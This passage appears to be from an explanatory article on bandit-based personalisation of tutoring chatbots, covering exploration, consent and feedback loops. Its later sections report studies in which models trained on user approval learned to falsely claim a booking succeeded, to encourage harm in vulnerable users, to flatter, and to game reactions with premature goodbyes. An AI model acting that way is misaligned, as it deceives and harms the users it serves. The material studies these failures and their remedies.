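Thompson sampling explores more when there is more doubt about which style is better. After the unlucky start, the next question has a one-in-six chance of getting a step-by-step answer. If the next eight answers are all short and the user likes four of them, that chance rises to 23%, because the estimated like rate for short answers has fallen. Exploration becomes rare once the evidence is clear. With 14 likes for 20 step-by-step answers and 10 likes for 20 short ones, the chance of a short answer is about 10%. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, it is below one in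 10,000.

If the tutor shows both formats side by side, the student always sees the better one but has to read more. Earlier, the tutor needed about 46 answers in each format to make the gap twice its standard error, or 92 questions with one answer each. A student who rated both answers in each pair would provide the same evidence in 46 questions. If the student must pick a winner, and picks at random when both answers work or neither does, step-by-step wins only 60% of the time and the tutor needs about 96 questions. A "no preference" button removes most of that noise. These figures assume that the two answers succeed or fail independently. If hard questions tend to spoil both, pairs do better, because the difficulty affects both answers.

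Asking the student which formats they prefer interrupts them, but it doesn't require giving them inferior answers, and one reply can cover several formats. Asking is less useful for a format the student has never tried, so the tutor still needs to explore a little afterwards.

### Limits on the choice probabilities

Designers often stop Thompson sampling from becoming too certain by setting a minimum and a maximum probability for each choice. For a choice between two actions, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) gives the rule as

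$$\text{clip}(\pi)=\min\bigl(\pi_{\max},\max(\pi,\pi_{\min})\bigr),$$

and uses limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations. *reBandit* (2024), which describes the algorithm behind MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, sets them at 0.2 and 0.8. One purpose is to let researchers use the recorded probabilities for later analysis. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), on the walking app, adds that the limits keep the algorithm learning and prevent it from locking itself into one policy.

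With this protection, the agent never stops giving some answers in the less effective style. With a minimum probability of 0.2, a student who clearly does better with step-by-step answers still gets a short one on a fifth of all questions. If the two styles' success rates differ by 0.2, the student loses one success in every 25 questions, or one in every 50 with a minimum of 0.1. The loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, so the guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero no longer holds. A minimum makes most sense when the student's tastes may change. If they don't, its main benefit is better data.

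*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) applies the same limits to whatever bandit algorithm the designer has chosen. It computes the algorithm's action probabilities, then adjusts them to fit the limits before drawing an action. This makes even an upper-confidence rule partly random.

With more than two actions, raising one probability means lowering others. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) subtracts the same amount from every probability and raises any result below the minimum to the minimum, with the amount chosen so that the total is 1. This gives the closest valid set of probabilities to the original. Suppose Thompson sampling would choose three styles with probabilities of 0.82, 0 and 0.18, and the minimum is 0.1. Subtracting 0.05 from each and raising the second to the minimum gives 0.77, 0.10 and 0.13.

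The minimum probability for each option has to shrink as the number of options grows. With six styles and a minimum of 0.1, the best style can get at most half of the questions. With FABLE's 18 combinations, a minimum of 0.1 is impossible because the minimums would add up to 1.8.

### Users who leave early

A trial costs something now and pays only if the user stays. Suppose the tutor knows that short answers succeed half the time, while step-by-step answers are equally likely to have a success rate of 0.7 or 0.2. Their average is 0.45, so trying one loses 0.05 on the present question. If it succeeds, which happens 45% of the time, the expected rate for step-by-step answers rises to 0.589 and the tutor switches. The trial is then worth

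$$0.45\times(0.589-0.5)=0.04$$

on each later question.

The trial is worthwhile if the student asks two more questions, but not if they ask only one. For a student who has an even chance of leaving after every question, the expected number of later questions is one, so the tutor should stay with short answers. Standard regret calculations don't account for this because they fix the number of turns in advance. They also leave out the possibility that a bad trial causes the student to leave.

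What a shared model learns by exploring with one user can benefit later users, as it did for CODuel's later students. A per-user model doesn't carry what it learns over to other users, so it should explore early, with little burden on the user, and only among options that have a real chance of being best.

### Actions that no experiment may include

Some actions should be excluded from the experiment altogether. A student may have forbidden the tutor to read old conversations, or a teacher may have ruled out full solutions to graded homework. Subtracting a large penalty from a forbidden action's score fails with Thompson sampling because, as Jin and colleagues explain, an optimistic draw can outweigh the penalty.

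Suppose the best permitted action scores 0.3, and a forbidden one has a mean of −1 after the penalty and a standard deviation of 0.5. The forbidden action's sampled score will be higher about 0.5% of the time. If its estimate doesn't change, the agent has about a 61% chance of taking it at least once in 200 requests. A minimum choice probability would be worse, since with a minimum of 0.1 the agent would take the forbidden action on at least a tenth of turns on average.

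The agent should therefore build the list of permitted actions first, then draw preferences and apply any limits to what remains. FABLE works in this order, and user feedback can't add anything to its list. The method's safety depends on that list, which FABLE takes as given. Its regret guarantee offers no protection if a harmful action is on the list by mistake.

### MathBot: a bandit against random choice

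*Bandit algorithms to personalize educational chatbots* (Cai, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) measured how much exploration disadvantaged real learners. The chatbot, MathBot, taught arithmetic sequences using hand-written rules. In earlier tests, some people had found the lesson too slow and others too fast. Before each assessment question, the new version could therefore show an explanation, a practice question of the same form, both, or neither.

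The reward for each question was

$$150\times\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}-\text{seconds spent},$$

where the first term is 150 if the learner's first attempt was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers expected a 30-minute lesson on 12 concepts, or 150 seconds for each, and so valued a right answer at that much time. A bandit using Thompson sampling chose among the options on the basis of the learner's score in a quiz before the lesson. In the comparison group, the program chose at random. The bandit group had 239 people and the random group 228, and both counts include the same 30 pilot users, whose random lessons gave the bandit its starting data.

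Learners in the bandit group took 149 seconds less to finish on average (95% confidence interval 32 to 266), a reduction of about 12%, and scored about the same on the final quiz. Partway through, 9% dropped out, compared with 15% with random choice. The difference in dropout matters most for a conversational agent, because it suggests that careless exploration makes people quit.

Cai and colleagues then estimated how well each group's data would serve future learners. They used the random group's outcomes to estimate each policy's value, and didn't run the final policies on new people.

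| Policy | Estimated reward per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy learned from random choices | 55.0 | 46.3 to 63.6 |
| Bandit's final policy | 46.3 | 41.7 to 51.0 |
| Explanation only (the original lesson) | 35.9 | 30.9 to 40.8 |
| Neither | 21.2 | 15.0 to 26.5 |
| Practice question only | 14.4 | 8.8 to 20.1 |
| Explanation and practice question | 1.0 | −6.7 to 8.7 |

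The two learned policies did not differ significantly, but the interval for their difference was wide, from 11 points in the bandit's favour to 28 points against it. Random choice may well have produced the better final policy, as one would expect given its more even data.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much learners lost to the experiment. The four fixed options average about 18 points, so learners given options at random earned about half of what they would have with the original lesson. During the experiment, learners taught by the bandit earned between 10 and 29 points more than they would have with random choice. That is close to the result for the original lesson, so they seem to have lost little or nothing to the exploration.

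The evidence for personalisation is weaker. The researchers fitted three policies to the random data. The best one used the same option for everybody on a given question, and the two that took the learner's quiz score into account did worse. Much of the improvement over the original lesson may therefore come from matching the pace to the question. The bandit was also a shared model that each person used for only one lesson, so most of what it learned from one learner helped the next.

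### Oralytics: learning when to send a message

Oralytics is a phone app that sends messages to encourage toothbrushing. Its trial is one of the better-documented cases of an algorithm that kept learning while people used it, though the app doesn't hold open conversations. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a message, and a sensor in their toothbrush recorded their brushing.

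In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that made only 140 decisions per person. Participants didn't brush at all on nearly half of those occasions. A message today could make the next one less effective, which is a reason to use full reinforcement learning, but the team expected a model of such delayed effects to be too inaccurate with so little data. They therefore chose a bandit and subtracted an estimated penalty from the reward for messages likely to burden the participant. They also capped the brushing score at 180 seconds so that the algorithm had no reason to encourage overbrushing.

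The algorithm's prior came from a pilot with nine people and the judgement of specialists. It chose messages using that prior alone until after the fifteenth participant had joined, which the researchers expected to take about five weeks. From then on, it updated its policy every Sunday by fitting one shared model to everyone's data. It also used a smoother rule than standard Thompson sampling, so that small changes in the data would not cause large changes in the probability of sending a message.

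After the trial, the researchers built simulated versions of 72 participants to check the decision to share one model across participants. Brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate ones. They conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but the 0.3-second gain is very small, and the two methods were indistinguishable for the participants who brushed least.

They also tested whether the algorithm's apparent learning was real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial as if messages had no effect in that situation, and compared the result with the actual trial. The comparison supported the algorithm's estimates in some situations. Messages seemed to help in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning when someone already brushed well, had received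 more messages and had used the app. In a third situation, the algorithm's estimate of the messages' benefit rose steadily, but it rose similarly in simulations where messages had no effect. A rising estimate for one student could be equally misleading. The trial had no group with a different algorithm, so these results don't show how much the algorithm's learning improved anyone's brushing.

Live learning also needs a plan for failure. Each participant's phone stored a schedule of messages for the rest of the trial. The phones used these schedules when the learning software went down on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each time. If the system could not build a schedule, it decided each message by a coin toss. The system also kept malformed data out of the updates.

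*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of Oralytics and MiWaves. Staff or software checked that choice probabilities stayed within their limits and that nobody received an unreasonable number of messages, and neither check found a violation. A different fault occurred on the first day of MiWaves, when staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm. Its list of users no longer matched the real one, so one participant received the option meant for another. An agent with a separate model for every user would need to guard against the same mistake, since a mix-up could give a user answers meant for someone else and train the user's model on the wrong person's preferences.

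### Rewarding an agent for learning about its user

The agents described so far explore by trying different actions and waiting for a reaction. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead train a language model to find out about the user through conversation. A second model reads the dialogue after each turn and gives a belief $b_t$, the probability of each possible type of user. The language model earns a bonus when that belief improves:

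$$r_t=R(s_t,b_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t).$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for the conversation $s_t$ and reply $a_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ scores the belief. In the simplest accurate version, $\Phi$ is the probability the belief assigns to the user's true type.

Suppose a student learns best from hands-on exercises, and the tutor's belief assigns that type a probability of 0.5. The tutor asks how the student likes to study, and the reply raises the probability to 0.8. With $\gamma=1$, the question gets a bonus of 0.3. A second question that raises the probability to 0.9 gets 0.1. The bonuses add up to the total increase, here 0.4, however many questions the tutor asks, so it gains nothing by asking about what it already knows. Rewarding the tutor with the full probability at every turn, 0.8 and then 0.9, would encourage it to prolong the conversation.

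A bonus of this form provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It is meant to make that policy easier to find, because the ordinary reward arrives only at the end and doesn't show which early question helped.

The researchers tested the method in two settings, with language models playing the users. In the first, a fitness adviser had to learn about a user's lifestyle, including their age, personality and injuries, before recommending an exercise strategy. On their project page, Wan and colleagues report that the initial model chose the right strategy 54% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning over whole conversations raised this to 68.5%, and the curiosity reward raised it to as much as 87.5%. In the second, a teacher adapted to a student's preferred way of learning. In evaluations by another language model, every bonus tied to the student's true type improved personalisation. One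 version, which scored the logarithm of the probability, also improved conversation quality over ordinary training, while some others lowered it.

The training produced a shared model that can use questions to gather information about a user. Its weights don't change as it interacts with a particular user, and the information it gathers is kept only in the conversation. This is useful during a cold start and avoids trying out bad answers on the user, but the user has to answer questions instead.

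The policy's behavior depends heavily on the choice of $\Phi$. The researchers also tried a bonus for certainty, which rewards confidence in the wrong type as much as confidence in the right one. The teacher then persisted with hands-on lessons even when a student had asked for stories. They call this "controlling behavior", in which the policy steers the conversation until the user looks like a type that is easy to classify. Using the true type in the reward largely solved the problem, but the true type is available only in simulation. A designer who kept training with this reward on real users would need reliable labels or would risk bringing the problem back.

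Even an accurate bonus does not account for the user's privacy or patience. It rewards a question about an old injury, a diagnosis or a family problem if the answer would make the agent's belief about the user more precise. Wan and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy a conversation more when it encourages them to share personal ideas voluntarily. But they tested on simulated users, which cannot show when a real person would feel interrogated or would answer only because the agent had asked. A designer can reduce the risk by defining user types only by traits the task needs, penalizing every question, and removing sensitive questions from the permitted actions unless the user raises the subject.

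### Should the agent ask before it experiments?

Participants in the Oralytics trial consented through procedures that a university ethics board had approved, and the researchers had registered the trial in advance. A company can run similar experiments on users of its commercial chatbot as part of ordinary service.

There is a case for experimenting without asking the student, because the agent has to answer in some style anyway. A fixed style is also a guess about what suits the student, and the lock-in example shows that it can do lasting harm without anybody noticing. Most trials of style are minor, and asking permission before each one would probably annoy people more than an occasional short answer. Asking could also change their reactions, since a student who knows that an answer is a test may judge it differently. In a per-user model, the student who has to put up with a trial is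 also the one who may benefit from it.

The objection to exploration is that, unlike an honest mistake, it deliberately gives the user a response estimated to be worse. The tutor might give a short answer, for example, when its estimates are higher for a step-by-step one. The student can't see this and may blame themselves for not understanding. An inferior explanation the night before an exam, or a colder tone with someone in distress, can do harm that later improvement does not repair. The argument about who benefits also fails for a shared model, where a person who leaves early has received worse responses so that other people can get better ones.

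The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as consent. A line in the terms of service may legally cover data collection, but few users would realize from it that the agent sometimes chooses an answer it rates lower. Asking users once, in plain words, whether the agent may try different styles avoids constant interruptions. A common objection to asking is that people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which distorts the results for a shared model. This matters little for a per-user model, which needs to learn only about a user who has agreed.

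Control matters as much as the initial permission. A student should be able to turn exploration off, and to set a preference such as "always show the steps" as a rule that the agent no longer tests. A button that immediately supplies the other format would limit the time lost in most failed trials to a few seconds, and pressing it would show which format the student prefers. With these controls, one general permission seems enough for trials of length or layout. But where a bad answer could affect someone's health, safety or exam result, the agent should ask about the particular choice or use the option it already has good reason to trust.

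## How adaptation changes its own data and its user

A student can agree to the tutor's experiments without knowing how they will affect later lessons. Each answer the tutor gives determines which reactions it can observe next, and over time may also change what the student likes. This creates a feedback loop, in which the tutor learns from data that its own behaviour helped to produce. Several such loops can affect a conversational agent, and they need different remedies.

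### How each loop works

In the simplest loop, the tutor gets feedback only on the answers it gives, so without exploration it can get stuck on a poor choice. With a large shared model, predictions about people's reactions become unreliable for replies unlike the ones people have already seen. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained reward models to predict which of two replies an annotator would find more engaging. A reward model was right only 50% to 55% of the time on interactive chats collected after its training data ended, barely better than guessing.

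An agent's words also become part of the conversation it reads next, and language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that using them could not raise the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

Another loop starts when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose a tutor gives step-by-step answers to 100 students. Sixty of them like 80% of these answers and the other 40 like only 30%, so students like 60% of the answers overall. That figure rises to 67.5% if half of the unhappy group leaves, and to 80% if all of them do. The tutor hasn't improved, but its designer may conclude that step-by-step answers suit nearly everyone. A starting belief learned from completed sessions, like CODuel's, would have the same bias if unhappy students tended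 to quit early.

The choice of measure can hide these departures. Nie and colleagues define "engagement depth" as the total engagement per user who engaged at all, so depth can rise when a new version drives away light users, even if nobody uses the chatbot more. Their other main measure, "engagement breadth", still counts the people who stopped, so the two have to be read together.

Users who stay may adjust to the agent. A student who keeps getting full solutions may come to expect them and get impatient with hints. The student's feedback then favours full solutions, which reinforces the tutor's behaviour as if it had been right from the start. Users can also change their behaviour while their preferences stay the same. If a student's complaints have no effect, the student may stop complaining, and the tutor then gets fewer signs of a problem that still exists.

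Finally, the agent can learn to produce the reward signal without helping the user. For example, a thank-you usually follows a good answer, but other behaviour can produce one too. If the agent tries that behaviour by chance and gets a reward, it does it more often. Cursor's Composer did this when it learned to ask questions instead of writing risky code.

### When satisfaction rises and the student is served worse

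A small model shows how a change in taste can make an agent look better than it is. Let $a_t$ be the share of the work the tutor does in answer $t$, from 0, where the student gets only a hint, to 1, where the tutor solves everything. The student's preferred share is $p_t$, and each answer moves it a fraction $k$ of the way towards what the tutor has just done:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+k\,(a_t-p_t).$$

The tutor measures satisfaction by how well the answer fits the student's present taste, while the original fit compares the same answer with the taste the student started with:

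$$s_t=1-(a_t-p_t)^2,\qquad f_t=1-(a_t-p_0)^2.$$

Suppose the student starts at $p_0=0.4$, the tutor always does 80% of the work, and $k$ is 0.1. Measured satisfaction starts at 0.84. After ten answers, the student's preference has moved to 0.66 and satisfaction has risen to 0.98, although the tutor's behavior hasn't changed. The designer then installs a new language model that does 90% of the work. Satisfaction drops to 0.94, still well above its starting value, but the original fit has fallen from 0.84 to 0.75.

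More generally, suppose the tutor gives $n$ answers at a distance $d$ from the original preference, then moves further away in the same direction, to a distance $d'$. Satisfaction ends up higher than at the start, and the original fit lower, whenever

$$d<d'<d\,\bigl[2-(1-k)^n\bigr].$$

In the example, $d$ is 0.4 and the upper limit is 0.66. Even a tutor that did all the work, at a distance of 0.6, would seem to satisfy the student better than it did at first.

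A learner can cause this drift by itself if its reward is slightly biased. Suppose students tend to thank the tutor a little more for fuller answers, so the best-rewarded answer always does 10 percentage points more of the work than the student currently prefers. Each answer then raises that preference by 1 percentage point. Satisfaction stays at 0.99, but by the 24th answer, the fit to the student's original preference has dropped to 0.89.

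The drift can also increase the total reward of a learner that plans ahead. Suppose the language model writes better solutions than hints. An answer that fits the student's taste perfectly scores 0.8 if the tutor does 80% of the work and 0.7 if it does 40%. For this student, the fuller answer scores only 0.64 at first, so a bandit with an accurate estimate of the student's taste would choose hints every time. Over 24 questions, however, fuller answers would score a total of 18.4 and hints 16.8, because the student gets used to fuller answers. A full reinforcement learner could therefore learn to change the student's taste.

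We can't tell from the model whether such a change is bad. A student who comes to enjoy harder proofs has also moved towards what the tutor showed, and that may be the purpose of the lessons. No one has measured $k$ for answer styles, so the model shows what can happen but not how fast it happens to real people.

### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the gap between approval and benefit. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model had short conversations with simulated users, who gave it positive or negative ratings. The researchers then trained it to write more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the others.

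In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In another, an assistant tried to book a flight, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

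The model also learned to treat users differently. Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This maximises reward, just as a tutor earns the most reward by giving proofs only to students who like them. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without these hints. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

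The researchers retrained one shared model in rounds instead of training a separate one for each user. They also wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. It is still good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

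Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. That test relied on votes, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so a model that wins approval by flattery would do well on it, just as it would on the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results, and it had no release test for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

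How much the votes contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI changed several things at once, said each had looked beneficial by itself, and called its explanation an early assessment. The episode supports a warning about using votes as a reward, but because the update altered a shared model, it does not show what happens when an agent learns from one person's votes.

An experiment on Meta's AI assistant isolates the effect of the reward more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, or "Love reaction" in the app. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much the predicted reactions counted towards the reward, and randomly assigned users to them.

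| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a Love reaction as they ended a conversation, so replies that included "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. By contrast, BlenderBot asked for information more often when Pang and colleagues chose its replies to make users answer. Both rewards were meant to measure whether people enjoy a conversation, but they had opposite effects on questions because each also rewarded a habit unrelated to enjoyment.

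### Agreement, memory and judgement

A model can become more agreeable without a reward from its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

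Without any history, the models gave sycophantic answers 30% to 73% of the time. The models then received a memory profile, which summarised what a student's conversations revealed, and an instruction to personalise the answer. This raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

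Raw conversations usually had a much smaller effect than profiles: 12 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude. Llama was the exception, at 25. Long conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three models. Much of the increase may therefore come from the instruction to personalise or from a longer prompt, rather than from information about the student.

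Knowledge of the user mattered more for political explanations. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. A conversation history made no significant difference by itself, but the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point when the model could infer a student's views very accurately from that history.

All the changes in this study came from text in the prompt, and no model learned from rewards. The results are still relevant to an agent that stores facts about one person, because those facts could make its answers more agreeable before the user has liked any of them. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general increase.

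Agreeable answers can also change the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of people's actions. In response to general requests for advice, the models endorsed the person's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. For Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be wrong, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

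The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

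This is strong evidence that one conversation can shift a person's judgement while winning their approval. It doesn't show how long the shift lasts or whether people acted on it. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people doubt themselves. The chatbots did not learn from their users, but the ratings indicate what a chatbot that did would have favoured.

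Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same, although it is observational. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether they could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe type, a potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

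In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received more thumbs-up votes than average. Sharma and colleagues also found about 50 cases in which people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and many of these people soon said they regretted it. If they had voted before sending the message, the conversation could have been recorded as a success. But users chose whether to vote, and those with problematic conversations may have differed from other users in many ways.

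### Engagement as a reward

Engagement is an attractive reward partly because every user supplies it, including people who never vote on responses. Unlike an annotator's rating, it comes from the person using the agent. It also reflects failures that the designer hasn't thought to measure, since people tend to leave a service that doesn't work for them.

Users' reactions carry some information about lasting value. Han and colleagues found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be using Meta's assistant in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The comparison controlled for first-day usage, but cheerful people may both give more hearts and stay longer.

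The best case for engagement comes from Meta's social chatbots. After the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues tested eight new versions on random groups of users for a week each, and seven increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in an early version to 5.8%, and unnecessary refusals to real users fell from over 20% to under 5%. People may talk longer to a chatbot partly because it works better.

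Even so, the chatbot's main reward came from trained annotators rather than directly from users' behaviour, because models of user signals proved too easy to exploit. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model of their votes scored long answers above questions. They also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Some models scored a reply mainly on the user's mood before it. The team therefore used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation only to help select training examples.

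The twelfth version showed that a reward based on annotators can fail too. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored this version's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, the highest figure so far, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started to overuse emojis.

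An increase in engagement doesn't show that people are better off. Nie and colleagues did not report whether users felt less lonely, slept better or had stronger friendships. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the largest gains in Love reactions came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In these areas, users may be especially inclined to reward comfort, and misplaced comfort may do the most harm. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the chatbot that left them less willing to repair a relationship, so even return visits can reward bad advice.

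Engagement is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a target. A sharp fall can indicate that something has gone wrong, but a rise can have several causes, some of them harmful. Good tutoring may even reduce engagement, since a student who has understood integration by parts has less reason to come back.

### Would a separate model for each user be safer?

None of this evidence comes from a model that kept learning online from a single user's rewards. Williams and colleagues expect the problems they describe to get worse with separate models for each user, because such models could adapt more closely to individual weaknesses. A change that affects one person would also be harder to notice, since a company that can see a general rise in flattery may never look at the one account where an agent has learned to praise every decision.

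The small amount of feedback from each user, however, makes it harder for a learner to detect that endorsement raises ratings. In the live-chat experiment of Cheng and colleagues, endorsement raised ratings of the answers by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points. If one person's ratings varied as much as different people's did, a learner would need about 75 conversations with endorsement and 75 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. One person's ratings probably vary less, and a bandit can start to favour the better-rated style before then. A model shared across users could collect this much evidence very quickly.

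Partial pooling would remove most of that protection. If earlier users liked flattery, the agent's starting estimate of a new user's preferences would already favour it, and the agent would flatter people who had never rewarded flattery.

The permitted actions also affect what an agent can learn. A tutor that chooses only between short and step-by-step answers cannot learn to lie about a booking, but it could learn to flatter if an "encouraging" style were added to its options. An agent that updates the language model's weights has no fixed list of actions to limit what it learns.

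### Remedies and their limits

The basic remedy for missing feedback is to keep exploring and to record the probability of each choice. A cap on adaptation also helps, because it keeps the agent close to the replies it has evidence about. After the failed twelfth version, Nie and colleagues decided that a reward model should prefer a new version's replies less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The next three versions improved engagement again. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin, since it comes from eight releases and one clear failure.

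A designer of a per-user agent could limit how far one week's feedback can move the preference vector. This limit would slow useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a student with an unusual need would wait longer for suitable answers. It may also leave some unwanted behaviour in place. Meta's assistant still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, even with the smaller weight on Love reactions.

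When unhappy users leave, the agent needs outcomes from them as well as from those who stay. The tutor could count a student's failure to return within two weeks as an outcome, or ask a random sample of students who left why they stopped. A better measure would be a short test a week later in which the student solves an integral without help. The test would also show whether the student had liked getting full solutions but learned nothing from them.

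However, delayed outcomes are scarce, and it is hard to tell which answer caused them. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than reactions to a single reply. Asking people later whether they regret a conversation can also miss harm. Sharma and colleagues found that most people who adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

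To limit changes in taste, a designer can subtract a penalty for moving away from the student's original preference. In the earlier model, let $b$ be the extra share of work that the biased reward favours, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a penalty $\lambda(a_t-p_0)^2$. The tutor then maximises its reward by choosing

$$a_t=\frac{p_t+b+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

Without the penalty, the student's preference drifts until the tutor does all the work. The penalty makes both the preference and the answers settle at $p_0+b/\lambda$. If $b$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the tutor ends up doing 60% of the work for a student who originally wanted it to do 40%. Doubling $\lambda$ halves that shift to 10 percentage points.

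The formula needs an accurate value for $p_0$, but the tutor has little data at the start, and the student's taste may already be changing while the tutor estimates it. The penalty also discourages good changes. If a student who once wanted full solutions becomes confident enough to work from hints, the tutor will keep offering too much help. A designer can have the tutor ask the student from time to time how they want to develop, and adjust the reference point to match the answer.

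Systems need checks against reward gaming that don't depend on the user's approval. A separate program can test whether the algebra is right or whether a booking exists, and reject an answer that fails even if the user would like it. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that Meta's assistant optimise for Love reactions only among replies that already score highly for helpfulness. In a weighted sum of the two scores, enough Love reactions can make up for a poor answer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when live tests look good.

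Such checks catch only the problems their designers anticipated. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model learned to discourage users from booking instead of lying to them, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging harm, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

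An agent could also write a second answer without the user's profile and check whether the two differ in more than style. Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect their own sycophancy with similar comparisons. But the models they tested were sycophantic in 30% to 73% of cases even without a profile, so agreement between the two answers wouldn't prove that either was sound.

Users can fix some of these problems directly if they can see, correct and reset their profile. A student who reads "prefers full solutions" can object that this was only true before the exam. Jain and colleagues propose that chatbots keep the profile visible, show which details influenced an answer, and let people choose how much personalisation they want. This works best when the profile consists of written notes, since the student couldn't interpret a list of 256 numbers.

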